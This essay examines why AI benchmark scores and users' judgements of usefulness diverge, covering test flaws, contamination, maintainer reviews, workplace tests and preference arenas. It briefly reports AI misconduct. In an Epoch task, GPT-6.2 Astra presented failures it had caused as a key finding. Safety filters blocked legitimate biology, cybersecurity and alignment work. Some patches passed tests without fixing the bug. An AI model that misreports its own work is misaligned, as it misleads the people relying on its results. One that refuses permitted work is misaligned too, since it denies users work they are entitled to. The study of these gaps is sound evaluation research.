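# Measuring when AI benchmark gains and users' sense of usefulness come apart

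## What benchmarks and users each measure, and what counts as a divergence

In November 2026, OpenAI's new language model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second on Artificial Analysis' general capability index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It matched the leader on another index, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers had complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks and wrote summaries that were hard to understand.

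A model can improve on benchmarks without users finding it more useful. A capability index measures how well a model does on tasks chosen in advance that a program or a grader can mark. People at work judge whether the model helped with whatever came up that day, taking into account having to explain the task, wait, and check and fix the result. Buyers often choose a model based on the index and then depend on how useful it is in daily work, so it helps them to know when index scores and users' judgements diverge.

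### Benchmarks, model versions and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, normally run without a person taking part. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair $(Q, s)$, where $Q$ is the set of test items and $s$ is a function that gives each model a single score, which determines its rank. The score is usually a plain average, so a task that nobody does at work counts as much as one that thousands of people do daily. Indices such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merge many benchmarks into one scale.

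A model version is one set of weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) released under one name. The same version can appear in several products. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, OpenAI offers the same two models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through an interface for programmers. A company can also change the version behind a product without renaming the product, so careful comparisons use dated releases that the vendor has promised not to alter.

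Users reach a model through a harness, the software that turns the model into a working assistant. The harness includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the tools the model can call, its memory and its default settings. Published scores often measure the model and harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 67 on a coding index in the Codex harness, about level with Anthropic's Fable 5 in a different harness, Claude Code. Measuring what a new version changed requires keeping the harness the same. *AutoLab* (2026) did this for four pairs of old and new versions on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer versions scored modestly higher than their predecessors, and the fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored lower.

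### Four quantities under one word

People arguing about whether a release is "better" switch between four quantities. Benchmark capability is the model's benchmark score. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks the model helps their work. Measured productivity is the time taken, or the quality and quantity of work done, as recorded rather than recalled. The value of the work is what the output is worth to whoever uses it.

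When a model is updated, its benchmark score, the user's opinion of it, the time a task takes and the value of the finished work can each change without the others. For example, a hospital might switch to a new version of the AI model that an administrator uses to write a weekly staffing report. The score could rise because the new version is better at university physics, while the report still takes her fifty minutes and reads the same. Her opinion could improve because the new version has a friendlier tone and starts answering sooner, even though the score is unchanged and the report still takes fifty minutes. The time could fall to thirty-five minutes because the tables now fit her spreadsheet, but she saves only a minute or two at a time and never notices, and the hospital still wants only one report a week. Or the score, her opinion and the time could all stay the same while the report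 becomes more valuable because it forecasts next week's gaps in the rota instead of listing last week's. The managers who read it, and who never see the assistant, then hire fewer agency nurses.

In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Activity can also rise while delivered work falls. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million automated build-and-test runs by CircleCI, which provides them to software teams. Overall throughput rose 59%, but for the median team, throughput on the main branch (the shared copy of the code that finished changes go into) fell 7%.

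The last two quantities require distinguishing speed gain from value gain. Speed gain is how much faster a person does given tasks with AI. Value gain is how much more valuable the whole of that person's work becomes. METR (2026) made this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers, giving the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. The speed gain is very large compared with building the same dashboard by hand. But if the researcher would never have built it by hand, the value gain may be close to zero, because the dashboard was worth building only once it took little time.

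Everything on the human side can arguably be treated as one thing. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines "utility" as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the AI, calculated as a list of indicators after use minus the same list before. The baseline can be the person before any exposure to the system, which shows lasting effects such as learning or loss of skill, or the same person working unaided now, which shows immediate help. Choosing between two model versions requires a baseline the paper doesn't name, the same person working with the old version, because a new version can be much better than no tool and still be worse than the old one.

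### How each kind of evidence is collected

Benchmarks measure only capability. Preference arenas, surveys and complaints show people's opinions. A preference arena is a public site where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank models. Surveys ask people to describe or estimate what AI does for their work. Users also volunteer complaints, mostly on social media. These appear within hours of a release, but they are distorted by a selection effect, meaning that the people measured differ from those left out, because users with nothing to complain about rarely post.

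Telemetry is an automatically collected record of what users do with a tool. It covers behaviour at great scale but provides little evidence of whether that behaviour was worthwhile. In a randomised trial, people or tasks are randomly assigned to tools, so a difference in results between the groups is unlikely to come from differences between the people or tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the kind most relevant to version changes, in which participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and worked on the same programming task for eight hours.

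Researchers can also directly test how a model works with a person. These tests measure collaborative disposition, meaning the model's tendencies in working with someone, such as asking when a request is unclear, staying within the request, or reporting its own failures. Because human participants are slow and expensive, the tests often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human.

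### Gaps in level and gaps in change

"The benchmarks don't match reality" can mean two things, and evidence for one is regularly offered as evidence for the other.

A gap in level exists when a model scores high on benchmarks but is only modestly useful. The staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on their own recurring work and marked the output as they would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average, but that staff would have sent every task back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In a later round with newer models, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

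The newer models may still have been better than the older ones. A gap in change, where the score rises from one version to the next but usefulness does not, is a separate finding. A model can fall well short of its reputation and still become more useful with every release as its scores rise. The opposite also happens when a model that has long been good enough for a given job gains ten points but does that job no better. Only the gap in change matters to someone deciding whether to upgrade. From here on, "divergence" without qualification means that gap.

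### Counting the version pairs that disagree

Benchmark points and human judgements have no common unit. Nobody can say whether five points on an index should equal ten minutes saved, so it makes no sense to ask whether usefulness rose as much as the score did. But we can check whether both measures rank the same two versions in the same order, because stretching or compressing either scale doesn't change the ranking.

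To compare the usefulness of two versions, people should judge both in the same period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had raised their standards without changing how they ranked the models. A company that surveyed satisfaction with the old version last year and the new version this year would therefore tend to underrate the new one.

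For $n$ successive version pairs, let $\Delta b_i$ be the change in benchmark score across pair $i$ and $\Delta u_i$ the change in usefulness. The share of pairs on which the measures disagree is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\Delta b_i) \neq \operatorname{sign}(\Delta u_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they match. The numbers below are invented. Twenty people use both versions of each pair on their own work, without knowing which is which, and then name the more useful one.

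| Version pair (invented) | Benchmark score | Prefer newer / prefer older | Signs (score, usefulness) | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 41 to 48 | 13 / 7 | +, + | no |
| 2 to 3 | 48 to 55 | 8 / 12 | +, − | yes |
| 3 to 4 | 55 to 57 | 15 / 5 | +, + | no |
| 4 to 5 | 57 to 66 | 10 / 10 | +, 0 | yes |
| 5 to 6 | 66 to 64 | 6 / 14 | −, − | no |

Two of five pairs disagree, so $D$ is 40%. The step from version 5 to version 6 counts as agreement although users were worse off, because the score also fell and so would not have misled a buyer. The step to version 5 counts as disagreement because the score rose while usefulness stayed the same. A stricter rule that counted only moves in opposite directions would give 20%. Either rule is defensible if the analyst picks it before seeing the results.

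The example also shows how little a small panel can establish. If twenty people voted by tossing coins, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 8 would turn up about half the time, so the apparent drop at version 3 could easily be chance. Of the five results, only the 15 to 5 split would be rare under coin tossing, at about 4%. With two hundred people, a split at least as lopsided as 120 to 80, the same proportions as 12 to 8, would turn up less than 1% of the time. The number of pairs matters too, because two unrelated measures would disagree on at most one of five pairs about 19% of the time.

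Gutierrez and colleagues computed nearly the same statistic on real models, but measured agreement instead of disagreement. Their "pairwise ranking accuracy" is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order, which equals $1 - D$ when there are no ties. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average of five benchmarks matched the ranking by helpfulness on 54% of pairs under one measure and 48% under another, compared with 50% for guessing. Reweighting the benchmark items to fit preference rankings of other models raised the figures to 78% and 62%, so the items contained relevant information that was lost in the plain average. However, the preferences came from reward models, which are programs trained to predict ratings of answers, rather than from people at work. The pairs also came from a large pool of models rather than successive versions of one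 model.

Anyone who computes $D$ must also specify the benchmark, because different benchmarks can show gains at different releases. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-6 Astra scored two points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored no higher on the general index. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then gained five points on the general index and none on coding. A programmer and a scientist would therefore date the progress to different releases. The choice of metric can matter even within one narrow task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tracked language models as judges of search results, found that more exact matches with the reference judgements did not always come with a smaller average error.

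The other choice to declare is when to poll users. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that the mood at the launch of GPT-5 was very negative, but three months later he preferred a derivative of it for his own programming. If a panel had been polled in the first week and again in the third month, the same pair of versions could have counted as a divergence in one poll but not the other.

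### Four patterns behind the count

When both measures rise at different rates, the result counts as agreement under the order test, which is the right result for an upgrade decision. Uneven rates are to be expected because scores can rise gradually, item by item, while usefulness often jumps when output becomes good enough to accept without repair. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Earlier improvements on the task may have saved its staff very little work.

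Usefulness can also stay flat because earlier models could already do the user's tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged Anthropic's strongest public model not appreciably better than its Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but clearly the one to use for hard, long or complex tasks. Goedecke describes a different cause. A weak chess player loses to both a 1980s chess program and a modern one, and so can't feel the enormous difference between them. In that case, perceived usefulness has stalled because the user can't see the improvement, though measured productivity or the value of the work might still be rising. Recorded results can distinguish these two explanations, but an opinion poll can't.

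A model may become less useful to some people while its benchmark score rises, because an average can go up even when results on some items get worse. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) ran benchmark items repeatedly on successive versions of two small models. Results changed reliably on between 21% and 28% of items, and some of these changes were losses that offset part of the gains. Someone whose work resembles the items that got worse would find the new version less useful despite its higher average. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the proportions may differ in larger ones. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra, rose two points on Artificial Analysis' general index but dropped three on its coding index, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Usefulness can also fall because of behaviour that no test item scores, such as stopping early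 or doing more than the user asked.

Finally, users' preferences may differ by type of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. People also differ over a model's manner. OpenAI removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it in response to protests, and later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Every post carried the campaign's hashtag, so the collection documents what the objectors valued but cannot show how many users shared their views.

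In the invented table, the 10 to 10 tie at version 5 could come from twenty people who noticed hardly any difference, or from ten programmers delighted with the new version and ten writers who want the old one back. The first group can use whichever version is cheaper, but the second needs both. Telling these cases apart requires recording what each person used the model for and computing $D$ separately for each kind of work.

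## Reading a benchmark gain, and checking it against the standards of real work

Calculating $D$ requires the change in benchmark score between each pair of versions, but a score can rise for several reasons. The new version may be better at the work, its developer may have trained it on similar exercises, its training data may have included the answers, or the tests may accept poor work. These causes are easiest to tell apart on coding benchmarks, because researchers have checked both the test items and the code that passed.

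### What automatic grading leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that failed before the patch, to check that it fixed the problem, and tests that already passed, to check that it broke nothing else they cover. All of these tests should now pass.

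A program can grade thousands of patches by running tests, with little effort and the same result each time. But the benchmark can include only problems that come with tests, and the grade covers only what those tests check. A patch can pass even if it is three times as long as necessary or ignores conventions that everyone else on the project follows.

The tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal about coding ability, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the company's audit of that successor. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken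 (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so correct work failed. Others checked so little that half-finished work passed. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

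In the eight months before the audit, the best models' pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so at least 10 must have come from broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, but the engineers named lax testing as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Both shares are below 10%, so some passes probably came from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model might pass such a task by working out the hidden requirement from the surrounding code, or because it had seen the original solution during training.

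### Answers seen in training, and training towards the test

Overlap between test items and training data is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to it because the problems and their human-written fixes were public for years, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI gave two reasons for giving up on the benchmark, contamination and faulty design. A model that has memorized a fix will pass the tests. If a new version has memorized more fixes than the old one, its score will rise, but this won't help a programmer with a new bug.

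One way to check for contamination is to test a model on something too new for it to have learned much about. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test using *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago that models have learned a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest difficulty. Epoch then had models play the sequel, released this year, and Astra won 35%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier (top human players win about 95% of runs there, against 85% in the original). Still, Astra did better at the sequel than a model relying mainly on memorised strategies should have.

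A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train towards the test, by using thousands of exercises that resemble those items. Outsiders rarely see training data, so the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The clearest evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which looked for patterns in a large table of models' benchmark scores. One general factor, on which every benchmark counted positively, accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker factor separated models good at agentic tasks (long jobs done with tools, such as operating a computer) from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this second factor were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

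Epoch took the second factor as a sign that Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and that the gains hadn't fully carried over to mathematics. The factor was only borderline significant, and the models are now old. If Epoch is right, though, specialised training can raise a score while bringing a real improvement to people whose work resembles the training tasks and little or none to everyone else. A buyer can't tell from the size of the rise whether they would benefit.

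### How an index merges many benchmarks

Benchmarks also become less informative when they are saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments; and 100% on ExploitBench. Even if the next version is far better, it can gain only a point or two on such benchmarks, and whether its score rises or falls may depend on luck or a faulty test item.

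Saturation is one reason for using a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't have to take all of them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the method to chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ (unrelated to the disagreement share $D$) and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

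$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit models' actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

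Two of Epoch's example benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models in that range much better. At higher capabilities, WeirdML separates them better. By the same formula, a model at 169 should score three percentage points higher than a model at 166 on WeirdML (87% versus 84%), but less than one point higher on ARC-AGI, where both should score about 99%. The index can still rank these two models because other benchmarks remain hard enough to tell them apart.

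The estimates change as new results arrive, even for models that haven't changed. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166, respectively three and two points higher than in Lee's earlier breakdown. A comparison of a model's old and new versions should use scores from the same edition of the list, because otherwise the difference would include this drift.

Equal steps on the index also do not mean equal improvements. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on the assumptions of the model that produced them. We therefore cannot say that a release that gained six points improved twice as much as one that gained three.

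### What an average can hide

An index is based on the assumption that one number describes a model well enough. In Lee's breakdown, Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but it did worse than Fable 5.1 on software. A programmer who read only the overall figure would have picked the model that was weaker at programming. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to reduce the problem by giving each model four skill scores instead of one, though each is still an average over many kinds of task.

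A benchmark of professional tasks can hide a weakness in the same way. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released GDPx in November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialised data companies and span 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. The best model on release day, Opus 5.5, scored only 12%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but judged Astra bad at software engineering. If every task counts equally, Astra's lead is about six tasks.

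The choice of fields also affects the ranking. SemiAnalysis left out industries such as government and real estate because it expects the strongest models to matter most elsewhere, so first place on GDPx is weak evidence for someone who works in local government. Both leading models also have safety filters that sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit for unfinished answers, and wrote that either ranking could be called correct. The first ranking is the relevant one for a biologist, because a refused task is a failed task, but the refusals don't matter to a chip designer. Kan and colleagues also found OpenAI's recent models extremely unpleasant to work with, which the GDPx score doesn't reflect.

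Most headline scores also leave out time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' general index with a score of 65, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, with more than four minutes before the first output appeared. That may be fine for a legal search that runs overnight, but someone waiting for an answer could reasonably prefer a lower-scoring model.

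### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Researchers can find out how much of a score reflects the grading by taking work that passed an automatic test and grading it again by professional standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

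The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. It also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree about what is good enough, METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

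After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem, even though the tests were meant to check that they did.

The evidence for that gap in level is strong, but the evidence that maintainers' scores and automatic scores rose at different rates is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than automatic scores.

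Individual steps between models are more informative than the overall trend.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 problems) | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first release) | 30 | starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | hardly more acceptable patches; many that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality |
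| GPT-5 | 61 | much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | mostly better code quality |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the number of passing patches rose by nine, but the number a maintainer would merge barely changed. Someone who only wanted mergeable code would have gained almost nothing from that upgrade, at least without a round of revision. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose by only three, but the code improved in ways the tests couldn't measure. Models may also rank differently when maintainers judge their code. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had nearly the same test results, but GPT-5's code quality was weaker, which would count against it with a maintainer.

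None of these single steps is reliable, because each model had 95 problems and the reviewers rejected a third of the human code. METR also gave each model one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. A patch that needs one comment about naming is far more useful than one that needs rewriting, but both count as rejections. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old.

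In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores solutions by what a project's maintainers would require before merging them. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks on their own projects and set out their requirements in about 3,000 marking criteria. A language model applies roughly 60% of the criteria, and a maintainer has checked each one. Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

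Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 13% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, which contains 50 problems, while models reached 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierCode has both a stricter standard and harder problems, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributes to the gap. METR could separate these effects because it applied both standards to the same patches. FrontierCode is also a poor guide to small differences between models. Cognition published its charts without error bars, and if each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, a score of 13% on 50 problems has a standard error of up to five points. Each model ran in its own company's harness, and Cognition reported its score at whichever reasoning setting did best, so a user with a different harness or a lower reasoning setting might see the models ranked differently.

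### Would an employer accept the work?

Maintainers can judge only code, so Epoch AI used its own staff's jobs to test other office work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* began with the researcher Anson Ho, who gave AI agents tasks from his week in February 2026. The agents failed every task. The October test by Hong and colleagues was larger, with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

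Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of 65%, but the criteria they met may be the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand a task over to a model. In one research task, Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was studying that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet many of the criteria and still be worse than no report, because someone has to find the mistake before anyone relies on the conclusion.

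The staff's marking changed the models' scores a lot but their ranking only a little. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the leading commercial models handled those best and fell short on tasks that required judgement. Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI that month, but the two were roughly tied on Epoch's own work. Each model attempted each of the 11 tasks only once, so one bad run can move a model's average by several points. The tie therefore shows only that any difference was too small for this test to detect.

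Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November follow-up, but that doesn't show a lack of progress. A model could go from meeting 65% of the criteria to 90% and still fall short. To find out whether Fable 5.2 was more useful to Epoch than Fable 5.1, someone would have to compare their marks on identical tasks, and the set of tasks changes. Dropping a task once models can do it, as Epoch did with basic chart-making, keeps the test difficult, but it also lowers later averages and hides improvements that staff have begun to benefit from.

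### The case against benchmarks as a measure of usefulness

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that problems like these come from a single mistake. Benchmarks grade a system's output, but a system succeeds in practice only if it enables people to do more, and evaluators rarely check whether the grades predict this. To support their argument, they collected 28 documented cases (one passage counts 25) from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and traced them to three failures.

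In "proxy displacement", something easy to measure stands in for the thing that matters. For example, code generators with high test scores introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. Under "temporal collapse", evaluators mistake good performance with the tool for lasting ability, as when students finish more exercises with an AI assistant but can't apply what they practised later. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides bad results for some people or places, such as a medical system that didn't work as well at new sites.

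The cases show that a high score can coexist with a bad outcome, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because the collection consists of failures. The paper's claim that the gap is "systematic" goes further than its evidence, since there was no matching search for systems that scored well and then worked well. Many of the systems also have little to do with generative AI. Epic's sepsis model, which missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients, is a statistical warning system. COMPAS estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Both had reassuring validation results, but their failures are little help in predicting whether a new language model will be useful to an accountant.

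A more basic problem for someone deciding whether to upgrade is that these cases show a gap between score and usefulness in one system, but not how that gap changes in the next version. If 40% of one system's solutions are insecure, the figure for its successor might be 20% or 60%. Showing that a score can rise without usefulness rising requires evidence about successive versions, such as METR's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.

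Even so, the three failures make a useful checklist, and two of them have better support outside the paper than in its own cases. METR's reviews document proxy displacement on identical patches, and Lee's breakdown of Astra documents concealment by an average. Temporal collapse is harder to assess, because METR, Cognition and Epoch each judged finished work once and did not look at what happened to the people who used it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also accept that a deployment decision eventually requires a single ranking, but they would weight each indicator by user, goal and setting rather than weight every item equally for everyone. A programmer and a mathematician could then correctly rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders.

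### Large differences and small ones

The main counterargument is that benchmarks still predict usefulness when the gap between models is large enough. METR says its results don't make benchmarks worthless for comparing models, and its data support that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 easily beat the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet by either standard. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from realistic office and freelance work. They expected progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, although the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

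One of those three, the Remote Labor Index, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1%, achieved by Fable 5, in July 2026. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the July test gave each model over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Part of the rise since October may therefore come from the harness. Still, models that finish six times as many paid projects have very likely become more useful for such work.

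Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If skills that seem so different improve together, it's reasonable to expect untested skills to improve too.

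Epoch points out that this correlation is pushed up because some of its benchmarks include models released years apart, and a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost anything. The correlation may well be weaker among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones people choose between when they consider an upgrade.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of a lead matters. Suppose a model's lead in one field of work equals its lead on a general index plus a random swing, since every model does better in some fields than its overall score suggests and worse in others. Between Astra and Fable 5.1, a two-point lead on the overall index became a three-point deficit on the software index, a swing of five points. If swings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of five points, a model that leads by $g$ points on the general index has a $\Phi(g/5)$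 chance of also being better in the field, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

That chance is above 99.9% for the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 79% for GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's breakdown, and 66% for a two-point lead. The assumed spread is based on only one observed swing, which is weak evidence, and the calculation ignores contamination and training towards the test. If those inflate a newer version's score more than an older one's, the true chances are lower, especially where the lead is small.

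## Using preference arenas

When two models are only a few index points apart, benchmark scores can't reliably show which one people would find more useful. Preference arenas ask people directly. Visitors submit their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer, without knowing which model wrote it. But a vote only records which answer someone liked when they read it, and people often learn later whether an answer helped.

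### From a vote to a ranking

The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote at once or keep chatting with both until one is clearly better. The site discards conversations that name a model or its maker. Most people voted quickly, with the first 240,000 or so conversations averaging 1.3 turns, where a turn is one message and the replies to it.

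Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. For display, the site converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with rating $R_m$ beats one with rating $R_{m'}$ with probability

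$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_m - R_{m'})/400}}$$

If a new version is rated 50 points above the old one, it would win about 57% of the votes that pick a winner, since $1/(1 + 10^{-50/400}) \approx 0.57$. A 100-point gap corresponds to 64%, and a 10-point gap to 51%.

The size of the gap between two models depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. An overall rating averages over such differences. A new version that wins 57% of votes might be slightly better at everything, or it might win 85% of votes on a fifth of prompts and be no better on the rest (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 50% = 57%). In the second case, only people who send that fifth of prompts would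 notice an improvement, and it would be a big one for someone whose work consists of them.

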